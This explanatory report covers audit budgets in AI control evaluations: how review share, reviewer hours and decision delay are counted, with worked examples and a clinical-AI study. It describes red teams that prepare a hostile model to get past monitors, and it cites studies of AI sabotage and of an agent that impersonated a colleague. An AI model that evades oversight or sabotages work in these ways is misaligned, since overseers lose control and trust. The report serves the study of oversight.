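# Measuring the cost of human oversight in AI control evaluations

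## What is an audit budget in a test of AI safeguards?

An audit budget is the limit that a control evaluation sets on the amount of human review. A control evaluation tests whether safeguards keep an AI system's work safe even if the system is not trustworthy. Most of the systems tested are AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, such as changing a company's software or working through a disputed payment. Human review is one of the safeguards. In a review, a person checks one piece of the AI's work and then accepts, corrects or rejects it.

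Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a 2024 essay by the group that introduced the approach, says a developer can try to make sure that a model has no hostile aims, or that it could do no serious damage if it had them. The first is very hard to verify, because a model with hostile aims might behave well in order to look harmless. What a model is able to do is easier to measure. Redwood Research's *AI Control* therefore counts a model as controlled when it could not do damage however badly its aims were at odds with its developer's. Companies that take security seriously already reason this way about staff. They cannot prove that every employee is honest, so they limit the damage a dishonest one could do.

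*How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the test as a game between two teams. A blue team sets up safeguards, which may include automated monitoring, limits on what the agent can reach, and human approval for consequential actions. A red team prepares a model that tries to cause harm despite them. If the model fails, the developer has some evidence that the safeguards would hold. The strength of that evidence depends on the red team, which must be at least as good at finding weaknesses as a hostile model would be. In an essay, Redwood Research guesses that when a control evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from a hostile model below 1%, the real figure is more like 5% to 20%.

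The evaluation reports both safety, which is how often harm gets through or how likely it is to, and a usefulness score, which measures how much valuable work still gets done with the safeguards in place. Safety alone would be easy to achieve, since an agent that does nothing harms nobody. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) simulates an agent that handles payment disputes. Reducing the tools available to the agent lowered the rate of catastrophic failures from 4.48% to 0.60%, but also lowered the share of tasks done successfully from 84.51% to 60.06%. The cases are synthetic and the percentages don't describe a real payments firm, but someone who saw only the failure rates would miss a large loss of useful work. A usefulness score may also leave out the cost of reviewers' time, so the evaluation needs to account for the audit budget separately.

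### Why the test has to ration review

From here on, this report uses an invented example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. A firm runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and reviews 2% of them, or 200. A review takes 10 minutes on average, and each reviewer can spend 5 hours a day reviewing.

Suppose first that the firm's evaluation sets no limit on human review and that its reviewers are perfectly reliable. A person reviews every task and rejects every harmful one. This would happen with almost any AI system and almost any set of other safeguards. An excellent automated monitor would get the same perfect safety result as one that flags tasks at random, so the evaluation would measure only the reviewers.

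It would also have measured a deployment that the firm will never run. Reviewing all 10,000 tasks would take 100,000 minutes a day, or about 1,667 hours, so the firm would need 334 people each reviewing for 5 hours a day. Redwood Research notes that when oversight is expensive and slow, a developer can apply it only to a subset of actions. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of research priorities with a companion report on agents, states that human approval of each action becomes impossible as agents take on longer and more complex chains of action.

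A test can measure how much the other safeguards help only if it limits human review. Suppose exactly one of the day's 10,000 tasks is harmful. If the firm picks its 200 reviews at random, a person has a 2% chance of seeing the harmful task. If an automated monitor ranks the tasks by how suspicious they look, and ranks them well, the harmful task will almost always be among the 200. A test with a 2% budget can measure this difference, which is entirely due to the monitor.

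The chance of auditing a harmful task also depends on how many there are. If there are 50 in a day and reviewers audit a random 2% of all tasks, the chance that they see at least one harmful task is about 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. A small budget is therefore weakest against rare failures. Redwood Research raises a similar concern about harm concentrated in a few actions or a short period.

All of this arithmetic assumes that reviews are infallible, as does much of the research. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that control studies give the evaluation a limited budget of trusted human labour and then assume that an audit reveals a successful attack. Real reviewers miss some attacks, so a budget of 200 reviews gives less protection than this arithmetic implies.

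### Three ways of counting

Control studies commonly express the audit budget as a share of outputs. Lim, for instance, ran the payments simulation with budgets of 2%, 5% and 20%. Studies can also express the budget as working time or waiting time, but converting between these three measures requires further information.

The review share is the fraction of all tasks that a person reviews. In the example it is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Automated monitors often sift the work first, so that people see only what the monitors flag, but the unflagged tasks still count in the denominator. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects figures that two leading AI developers have published voluntarily. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and people review about 50 of those. That is 0.05% of the flagged transcripts and about 0.0001%, or less, of the agents'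 activity. At OpenAI, the published figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs were sent for review. The invented firm reviews a much larger share than either company. At OpenAI's rates it would carry out between one review a day and one every ten days.

The same unit appears outside control research. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies can rely on AI agents for professional work. It reports the percentage of cases that must go to a human for the agent and human together to reach a set level of reliability, and treats operating cost separately.

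Reviewer hours are the working time people spend on reviews. Unless stated otherwise, this means active time, when someone is reading, checking and deciding, and excludes time the work sits in a queue. The example firm's 200 daily reviews take 10 minutes each, for a total of 33 hours and 20 minutes a day.

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), a study of automated scoring for AI systems that hold spoken conversations, includes an internal estimate of the hours human scoring would take. A trained rater needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a 5-minute session, three raters score each session, and a weekly batch holds 100 sessions. At 7 minutes per rating, that makes 2,100 minutes, or 35 hours a week, about 0.88 of a full-time post. Using three raters instead of one triples the hours, though the share of the batch reviewed is 100% either way.

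Decision delay, often called latency, is the time from when work goes out for review to when a person decides on it. Suppose one of the firm's tasks goes to the reviewers at 4 p.m., someone opens it at 9 a.m. the next day, and the decision comes ten minutes later. The decision delay is 17 hours and 10 minutes, of which 10 minutes is reviewer time. If the firm reported only the hours its reviewers worked, it would leave out the overnight wait.

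### Minutes, wages and what a team can get through

A dollar figure for review combines the minutes spent with the reviewers' wages. If the example firm hires reviewers in a cheaper city, its bill falls but it still uses 2,000 minutes a day. If it cuts each review from 10 minutes to 8, it uses only 1,600 minutes. The dollar figure alone doesn't show which change occurred, and it goes out of date when wages change. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, therefore recommends that studies report checking time where they can record it, and that they list the cost of running the AI model in money, in a separate column.

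Capacity, the number of reviews a team can complete in a day, is separate from price. More money increases it only after a delay, because somebody has to find and train new reviewers. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* roughly estimates that automated scoring would replace most of a full-time post with a bill of a few dollars a week, but it treats this saving as less important than the gain in capacity. Three-rater scoring limits how many sessions the team can check, and automated scoring with human spot checks would raise that limit to about 1,000 sessions a week without more raters.

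*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, puts the relation between quantity and capacity into symbols. Let V be the number of outputs that go to review in a period and L the reviewer time that each one needs at the required depth. The load is then

W = V × L,

and the team copes as long as W does not exceed its capacity C, the reviewer time available at that depth in the same period. For the example firm, V is 200, L is 10 minutes and W is 2,000 minutes. One reviewer supplies 300 minutes a day, enough for 30 reviews. Six reviewers supply 1,800 minutes and fall 20 reviews short every day, so that after a working week 100 tasks are waiting. Seven supply 2,100 minutes and keep up, barely.

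Because the load is a product, its growth compounds. If V and L grow at rates g_V and g_L, the load grows at a rate g given by 1 + g = (1 + g_V)(1 + g_L). Suppose the firm's task volume rises by half and the tasks become complex enough that a review takes 12 minutes. If the audit budget stays at 2% of tasks, the firm now does 300 reviews a day, which take 3,600 minutes, 80% more than before.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that firms set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer in advance and track measures such as the age of the queue and the number of approvals per hour. When the load exceeds the limit, a firm can accept more delay, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The first option slows decisions, the second reduces output, and the third adds hours and wages.

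Capacity also depends on how many people can do each kind of work, not just on the total number of reviewers. Gan and Gan give an example from academic publishing. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8%, and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviewers' reports against each other and help to reach decisions, grew by only 31.9%, and the submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. If only one of the example firm's seven reviewers could judge changes to its payment software, its capacity for that kind of task would be 30 reviews a day, not 210.

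### Review before and after the work takes effect

Blocking review must finish before the AI's work takes effect, while after-the-fact review covers work that already has. For example, review of a refund is blocking if the money isn't paid until a person approves it, and after the fact if the agent pays it and a person checks it the next day. The companion report from Singapore AISI lists approval checkpoints, live monitoring and batch review among the forms of human oversight, and advises matching the intervention to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Approval checkpoints are blocking, but batch review can be either kind, depending on whether the work is held until it has been reviewed.

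Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, classify AI supervision by its timing and set out what each kind needs to work. Real-time supervision fails when harm arrives faster than a person can understand the situation and react. Correction afterwards works only if someone can reverse the action or repair most of the damage. The paper's example is bank fraud, where banks use both, stopping some fraudulent payments as they happen and catching others in time to reverse them. If an agent sends confidential records to a stranger, however, nobody can reverse the disclosure.

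Lim makes the same distinction. A monitor that flags a dangerous action after the agent has carried it out is an audit tool and cannot prevent the action. In the payments simulation, safeguards stopped a risky action 39.52% of the time when the firm had a point where it could hold actions before they happened, and 0.47% of the time when it had none. The average rate of catastrophic failure was 3.13% with a holding point and 5.53% without one. The simulation was built to show this kind of dependence on a holding point, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than its size.

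For the example firm, the 200 daily reviews take 33 hours and 20 minutes of reviewer time and the review share is 2%, whether review is blocking or after the fact. Blocking review makes the 200 tasks, and any work that depends on them, wait for a decision. After-the-fact review avoids that wait, but a harmful task can do damage throughout the decision delay.

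## What does counting the share of tasks reviewed capture and miss?

Researchers can calculate the review share from just the number of tasks an agent did and the number a person reviewed, without timing the reviewers or finding out what they earn. They can also use it to compare studies of different sizes, since 200 reviews out of 10,000 tasks and 15 out of 750 are both 2%.

Researchers can also calculate the share of tasks reviewed from saved runs. If a person looks at a task only after the agent has finished, the decision to review can't affect what the agent did. Researchers can save each run once and work out how many tasks different review rules would have sent to people, without running the agent again. If reviewers can step in during a run, they change what the agent does next, so researchers have to run or simulate each rule separately.

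The share of tasks reviewed can reveal a fall in oversight that other measures miss. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company whose programmers were producing more code with AI than their colleagues could review. The share of finished code changes that had received a substantive human review dropped from about 48% to about 21%. The time it took to finish a change rose through 2025 and then fell, which looked like a recovery, but the company had dealt with the review queue by sending less work through it.

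### The READY study

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, use the share of tasks reviewed as the main result of their evaluation method, READY. They tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases from their own set of hospital-record audits, *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026). In each case, the system gets one patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, report that the record lacks the necessary data, or report that the case is medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence as a percentage. Several AI models produced the reference answers by applying rules that clinicians had validated, and a board of clinicians checked a sample of the answers.

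READY accepts an answer if the agent's stated confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a person. The researchers randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. On one half, they chose the threshold for each system that sent the fewest cases to people while keeping estimated reliability at least 5 percentage points above a target. They then tested that threshold unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached the target, so landing just above the target by luck was not enough.

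Reliability here means the share of cases that the agent and the reviewers together get right. Let c be the share of cases accepted without review, a the accuracy of that accepted work, and h the rate at which reviewers get their cases right. Then

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

The researchers measured c and a, but no clinician reviewed the cases that the thresholds sent to people. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of these cases right, regardless of difficulty, and that every review would cost the same. Because accepted work was always less than 90% accurate, the first assumption meant that no threshold could bring reliability above 90%.

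The main comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, at a reliability target of 76%. The accuracy of accepted work can be calculated from the published shares and reliabilities.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review (threshold-setting half) | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Review share (test half) | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of accepted work (test half) | 78.1% | 83.7% |
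| Reliability with review (test half) | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

For Sonnet 5, the formula gives 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9, or 85.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its stated confidence better predicted which of its answers were wrong. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet 5 would have higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 60% for GPT-5.4, and guessing would give 50%.

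The two systems' accuracy was nearly identical only on the half used to set the thresholds, where GPT-5.4 got 273 cases right and Sonnet 5 got 272. On the test half, the paper's results for each type of answer add up to 282 right for Sonnet 5 (75.2%) and 260 for GPT-5.4 (69.3%). This difference can't have influenced the thresholds, which the researchers had already fixed, but it helps explain why Sonnet 5 ended up more reliable. A different random split might have produced different thresholds and a different gap in review share.

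The share of tasks reviewed can be noisy at a single target, as some of the other systems show. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence predicted its mistakes better, yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of tasks and MiniMax on 33.9%. An agent that states only a few confidence levels allows only a few review thresholds, and the nearest one that met the target for Qwen gave a reliability of 87.4%, far above the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro used so few levels that it could meet the target only if every task was reviewed. For this reason, Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

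### How good the reviewers have to be

READY also calculates the lowest reviewer success rate at which a chosen threshold still qualifies. Write Y for the target and a_low for the accuracy of accepted work at the lower end of its confidence bound. Setting the reliability formula equal to Y and solving for the reviewers' success rate gives

h_min = (Y − c × a_low) / (1 − c).

For Sonnet 5, a_low is about 79.5%, so accepted work contributes at least 0.704 × 0.795, or 56 percentage points, towards the target of 76. Reviewers have to supply the other 20 points from the remaining 29.6% of cases, which they can do if they get 67.7% of them right. With GPT-5.4, reviewers need to be right 80.5% of the time, so Sonnet 5 leaves more room for reviewer error. A firm can compare these figures with measured detection rates.

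A very small review share can leave reviewers unable to help. GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of cases to people and reached an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target, but it failed the stricter test. Even perfect reviewers would have raised its lower bound only to about 74%, because nearly all the errors were in cases that nobody reviewed.

The required share of tasks reviewed depends heavily on how often reviewers are assumed to succeed. When Chatrath and colleagues assumed an 80% success rate and chose new thresholds, GPT-5.4 needed review on 68.8% of tasks and Sonnet 5 on 41.6%. With perfect reviewers, the figures were 27.2% and 25.6%. The gap between the two systems falls from 27 percentage points to less than 2, even though the agents' answers are the same in both cases.

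The share of tasks reviewed also depends on the definition of success. In another analysis, the researchers counted a correct answer as a success only if the agent had reached it without a serious fault in its investigation. GPT-5.4 then needed review on 46.9% of tasks and Sonnet 5 on 41.6%. Across all the systems and a range of targets, the average share rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. Two studies' review shares are comparable only if the studies use similar targets, definitions of success and assumptions about reviewers.

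### When a smaller share means a lower cost

READY's simple cost formula is

cost per case = k + r × e,

where k is the cost of running the agent on a case, r is the cost of one review and e is the review share. The agent runs on every case before anyone decides what to review, so k is the same for every threshold. If r is also the same for every review, cost rises in a straight line with e, and the rule with the smallest share is the cheapest.

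If some reviews take longer than others, r is an average over the tasks a rule selects, so it can differ between rules. Suppose the example firm is choosing between two rules for selecting tasks to review. The first selects 200 tasks that take 10 minutes each, or 2,000 minutes in all. The second selects 150 tasks that take 16 minutes each, or 2,400 minutes. The second rule selects a smaller share of tasks but uses 20% more of the reviewers' time.

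This can't happen when a firm moves the threshold for a single agent. Lowering the threshold removes some cases from review and adds none, so the total review time falls however long each case takes. Variation in review times therefore doesn't undermine READY's choice of threshold within each system. The problem arises when someone compares two agents, or two methods of selecting cases, because the reviewed cases then differ.

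Chatrath and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as needing "a third more human work" than Sonnet 5. GPT-5.4 did need about a third more reviews, since it sent 147 of the 375 test cases to people and Sonnet 5 sent 111. But the hours would be equal if reviews averaged 10 minutes for GPT-5.4 and a little over 13 for Sonnet 5. The review share also leaves out any difference in what the two agents cost to run.

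They also tried a rule that sent every "missing data" or "medically ambiguous" answer to a person, along with any yes or no answer below a confidence threshold. On average, this rule reviewed 48.9% of cases, against 53.0% for a rule based on confidence alone. But cases with missing or ambiguous evidence could easily take longer to review. If the new rule's reviews took 9% longer on average, it would use more reviewer time than the confidence-only rule.

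The paper acknowledges that assuming every review costs the same is a simplification. READY can use the actual cost of each review where someone has recorded it, and Chatrath and colleagues want future evaluations to measure review time directly.

Research on legal document review has had the same problem. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant to a case, and software learns from those labels to rank the rest. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, note that most studies had treated every document as equally costly to review. In practice, a senior lawyer who labels the training documents may bill up to $1,000 an hour, while a contract lawyer who reads the others may bill $40. In one of their examples with equal costs, training the software for 20 rounds of 200 documents was cheapest. When a training document cost ten times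 as much as a later one, stopping after 9 rounds was 41% cheaper than continuing to 20, even though people read at least as many documents in total.

### Why reviewed cases may take longer

A firm that reviews only a few tasks will usually try to pick the suspicious ones, which may take longer than average to review. Suppose the example firm's 10,000 daily tasks would take an average of 10 minutes each to review, but the 200 tasks its monitor flags take 40 minutes each. Reviewing the flagged tasks takes 8,000 minutes, and reviewing everything would take 100,000, so the firm reviews 2% of its tasks but uses 8% of the hours that full review would need. It needs 27 reviewers, rather than the 7 it would need if the flagged tasks took 10 minutes each.

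In general,

share of full-review hours = review share × (average time for a selected task ÷ average time for any task).

A small trial could easily miss the difference. If the firm timed reviews of 200 tasks chosen at random, the monitor would flag only about four of them. The other 98% take 9.4 minutes on average, so the trial would probably give a figure near 10 minutes and the firm would hire far too few people.

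Cases sent to review can be very different from the rest. In the READY results, about 45% of Sonnet 5's answers that went to review were wrong, compared with 16% of those accepted without review, based on the published figures. The study has no review times, so it can't show whether wrong answers take longer to check. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) assumes they do. In its simulated review queue, checking a failure takes five units of time and checking a success takes one, so the reviewers' workload depends on which cases they get as well as how many.

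If that five-to-one ratio held in READY, Sonnet 5's review share of 29.6% would use about 42% of the hours needed to review every case, and GPT-5.4's 39.2% would use about 49%. The review share would understate the work for both systems, but the comparison between them would hardly change. GPT-5.4 would need 32% more reviews than Sonnet 5 and 31% more reviewer time. Unequal review times distort a comparison only if they affect one system's reviews more than the other's.

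Evidence that suspicious cases take longer to review comes mainly from other fields. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, recorded how long German radiologists spent on breast scans that AI had already sorted. They spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest, which made up 40.6% of the scans and about 54% of the reading time. Part of this gap may exist because radiologists moved on faster when they saw the normal tag. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, which covers four months of chest X-rays at one institution, partly supports this explanation. Reading times rose with the AI's abnormality score, but showing radiologists the AI's results also shortened their reading of normal X-rays.

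The difference can be much larger if selected cases get a deeper check. In Norway's breast-screening programme, doctors call back 3.2% of the women screened for further assessment. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimate that these assessments take about 39% of the time radiologists spend on screening each year (6.2 of 15.7 working years). They assume that each assessment takes an hour and each reading of a scan takes a minute. An assessment also involves new examinations, so it is closer to a full investigation of a suspicious task than to a second look at it.

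*Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) provides an example closer to the review of AI decisions. It examined appeals against decisions on an e-commerce platform. Successful appeals involved an average of 4.89 investigative actions, compared with 2.00 for failed ones. These are counts of actions, not minutes, but they suggest that finding a mistake takes more work than confirming a correct decision. If so, better monitors will make the average review slower, because more of the tasks they select will contain mistakes.

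### What the percentage is a percentage of

A review share also depends on what counts as one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from a research group that measures AI capabilities, treats a task as a unit of work that can't easily be split into independent pieces. By that definition, 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are 1,000 tasks, not a single 1,000-hour task. A firm may count tasks differently. If an agent solves 1,000 small problems overnight and a person checks one, the firm could report a review share of 0.1%, or 100% if its software logs the whole night as one task.

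Suppose each of the example firm's 10,000 tasks consists of 50 actions, such as opening a file or sending a message, and produces five transcripts. A reviewer needs 5 minutes to learn the background and 6 seconds for each action, or 10 minutes for a whole task. The table shows what reviewing 2% would mean for the same 500,000 actions divided in four ways.

| What the 2% counts | Number in a day | Reviews | Reviewer time |
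|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long tasks of 500 actions | 1,000 | 20 | 1,100 minutes |
| Tasks of 50 actions | 10,000 | 200 | 2,000 minutes |
| Transcripts of 10 actions | 50,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 minutes |
| Single actions | 500,000 | 10,000 | 51,000 minutes |

Each row covers 2% of the day's actions, but the last row needs 46 times as much reviewer time as the first. Nearly all of the difference is time spent repeatedly learning the background. The real gap may be smaller, since a day-long task probably has more background to learn. The published figures for Anthropic count transcripts and those for OpenAI count coding runs, so neither can be compared directly with the example firm's 2% of tasks.

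Counting actions can also mislead about how much a review covered. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague where some code was. It gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else and then waited for a reply until the run ended. Of the 98 actions in the run, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. A person who reviewed two actions at random would have about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of them. A person who reviewed exactly those two would see every change, but the share of actions reviewed would be 2% in both cases.

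An agent's mistakes can also increase the number of actions. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. If a person reviews two operations in either case, the share reviewed falls from 10% to 2.5%, though the reviewer does the same amount of work.

The tasks that agents can complete are also getting longer. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it, and estimates the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that that length rose from about 5 hours to about 12 between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. Newer models have since surpassed both. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities are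 getting harder to measure.

The exact lengths are less certain than the trend. METR warned in May 2026 that its set of tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, found that the doubling time for task length changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings contain a large systematic error.

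METR's figures measure how difficult tasks are for people, not how long it takes to review an agent's work on them. But if review time grows with the number of actions, reviewing the same share of tasks will take more time as tasks get longer. Suppose the example firm still runs 10,000 tasks a day, but each now contains 500 actions instead of 50. Reviewing 2% of them in full takes 11,000 minutes a day, five and a half times as much as before. If reviewers keep to 10 minutes per task, they can read only a tenth of the actions in each one. The firm would report a review share of 2% in both cases.

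## How many reviewer hours does oversight take?

To turn a review share into a number of staff, a firm needs to know how long its reviews take. If it runs N tasks a day and reviews a share e of them, each review takes t minutes on average, and each reviewer can review for H minutes a day, then

reviewers needed = (N × e × t) / H,

rounded up to a whole person. The example firm's 200 daily reviews need 7 people at 10 minutes each. At 90 minutes each, they would take 300 hours and need 60 people, and the review share would still be 2%.

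Researchers have published many figures for the "review time" of AI work, but a lot of them include hours when nobody was reviewing anything.

### Active, elapsed and paid time

Reviewer hours normally count active time. Elapsed time is the decision delay, including any wait in the queue. Paid time is all the time reviewers are paid for, including breaks, meetings and training.

In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) measure active and elapsed time separately. They studied code review at Meta, where programmers check each other's changes before adding them to the shared code. Active time, or "eyeball time", is how long reviewers look at a change on the review page. Another measure also includes the time the change spends waiting for review.

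"Review time" often means elapsed time. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) measures from the opening of a code change to its closure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) measures only up to the first human review, which leaves out any later rounds. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report a "review wall time" that includes both waiting and reviewing. By contrast, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, allowed human auditors 90 minutes of active work per project. Auditors could pause the timer while experiments or AI agents ran, and time spent writing reports did not count.

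Active time is the best basis for a staffing estimate, but a timer on the review page misses work done elsewhere. Suppose the example firm's timer shows 10 minutes per review. The reviewer also spends 4 minutes reading the customer's history before opening the task and 2 minutes refocusing after the previous case, and a colleague spends 5 minutes on a second opinion. The review then takes 21 minutes of staff time. If that is typical, 200 reviews take 70 hours, and the firm needs 14 people instead of 7.

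Elapsed time doesn't account for the number of people involved. If two reviewers check the same task side by side for an hour, the elapsed time is one hour but the labour is two hours. Paid time includes breaks and switching between cases, so it doesn't show how much of the day reviewers spent on review. If the seven reviewers work 8-hour shifts, the firm pays for 56 hours a day to get 33 hours and 20 minutes of review, or about 1.7 paid hours for each hour of active review. Paid time also leaves out the colleague's second opinion if the colleague is on another team's payroll.

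Active and elapsed time can change independently. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* covers emergency departments where software drafts the medical notes and clinicians correct them. For patients who stayed in hospital, clinicians finished the AI-drafted notes 3.4 hours sooner because they started on them sooner. But among 164 clinicians who worked both with and without AI drafts, the median active editing time did not differ significantly (19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without).

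The two measures can move in opposite directions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, the delay before a review grew about 3.5-fold, while the number of comments they left fell by 22%. Comments are only a rough sign of effort, but a firm that used the delay to estimate workload would have concluded that its reviewers were working much harder.

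### Why the median review is a poor guide

Suppose 95% of the example firm's reviews take 5 minutes and the other 5% take 105 minutes. The median review takes 5 minutes, but the mean is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 105 = 10 minutes.

Total reviewer time is the number of reviews multiplied by the mean review time. On a typical day, 190 short reviews take 950 minutes and 10 long ones take 1,050, for a total of 2,000. A manager who multiplied 200 reviews by the median of 5 minutes would get 1,000 minutes and hire four people instead of seven. The long reviews take more than half the total time, but the median would be the same whether each took 20 minutes or a whole day.

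A small trial can miss the long reviews. If the firm timed 20 reviews chosen at random, there would be a 36% chance that all of them were short, and the measured mean would then also be 5 minutes. Even a firm that knows the true mean will run short of reviewer time on some days. Seven reviewers supply 2,100 minutes, which is enough for a day with 11 long reviews but not for one with 12. If long reviews occur at random, about three days in ten will have 12 or more.

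Researchers have a good reason to report medians. *Not All Agents Are Equal* describes software measures of this kind as "heavy-tailed", meaning a few values are far larger than the rest, and it compares AI agents by rank instead of by average. This keeps a few extreme cases from deciding which agent looks better, but a firm has to pay for those cases too.

The choice between median and mean makes a large difference. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports that an AI assistant for code review cut one company's median review time by up to 47.5% but the mean by only up to 28.8%, because the assistant helped most with small changes. A firm that planned from the median might therefore overestimate how much reviewer time it would save.

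The median can also exaggerate an increase. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites figures that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, while average review time roughly doubled. Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market. Durations from this kind of log also tend to include waiting, so neither figure is a reliable measure of reviewer hours.

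### Measured times for reviewing AI work

Studies of AI-written code mostly measure elapsed time. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, accepted changes from OpenAI's Codex agent closed in a median of 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for accepted changes written by people. The paper describes this as a tenfold cut in review time, but someone might have spent much less than 18 minutes reviewing a change that closed in that time, or might not have reviewed it at all.

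*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) tracked the time from when a change was opened to when it was merged into a project's code. For changes written by AI agents, the median rose from roughly 20 minutes in May 2025 to 2–3 hours by early 2026. At least part of the increase probably came from projects starting to review these changes, rather than from reviews taking longer. Among projects that accepted agents' changes, the share that merged all of them without any review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% by February 2026.

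Adams and colleagues report that over a year at Meta, code changes per developer rose by 51% and significant lines per human-submitted change rose by 105.9%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. If review time depended only on the number of changes, the review load per developer would have risen by 51%. If it grew in proportion to the number of lines, the load would be about three times as large as before (1.51 × 2.059 = 3.1). The actual increase is probably between these two estimates, but Adams and colleagues don't report the active review times needed to settle it.

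Maddila and colleagues measured reviewers' active time in a randomized trial at Meta in late 2024. When a reviewer left a comment on a change, an AI model suggested a repair, to save the change's author some work. Reviewers who saw the suggestions spent 6.7% longer looking at each change (5.5% according to the paper's text), because they were also checking the AI's repairs. In a second trial, Meta hid the suggestions from reviewers by default, and their active time did not differ significantly from that of reviewers whose changes had no suggestions.

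The paper gives only percentages, not the minutes needed for a staffing estimate. Still, a 6.7% increase could matter to a team with little spare capacity. It would raise the example firm's daily load from 2,000 minutes to 2,134, which is too much for seven reviewers.

Studies of doctors who correct AI-drafted notes report how long the editing takes. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* timed documentation for 68 patients at an orthopaedic practice. Physicians took an average of 55 seconds to edit the AI's draft, compared with 81 seconds to write the documentation themselves. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-drafting software, cites a mean editing time of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulated consultations and calls measures of the editing burden "uncommon". In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a primary care study,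 revising the draft took an average of 15.2% of the consultation's length, or about a minute and a half for a 10-minute visit.

The emergency clinicians' 19.2 minutes is about 20 times as long as the orthopaedic practice's 55 seconds, although both figures are for doctors editing AI-drafted notes. The example firm would need one reviewer for its 200 reviews if each took 55 seconds, but 13 reviewers if each took 19.2 minutes. A firm therefore can't safely use a review time measured at another workplace, even one that does the same kind of checking.

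### What surveys add

Surveys can show how much reviewing people fit into an ordinary job. In *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025), 84% of the research software developers surveyed spent up to 5 hours a week reviewing code. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper arguing that AI agents should take over code review, cites an estimate that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code. That is 4 to 6 hours of a 40-hour week.

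The example firm has each reviewer spend 25 hours a week on reviews, which assumes that reviewing is most of their job. If it instead used engineers who could each spare 5 hours a week, it would need 34 of them for 10-minute reviews and 300 for 90-minute reviews.

Surveys are less helpful on whether AI makes reviews longer. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) reports that 29% of respondents found reviews took longer with AI, 24% saved time and 47% saw no change. Among those whose organisations still required a person to review every line of AI-written code, 38% were spending more time on review. These percentages are shares of respondents, so they can't show whether total review hours rose or fell, since a few reviewers who lost a day each could outweigh many who saved ten minutes.

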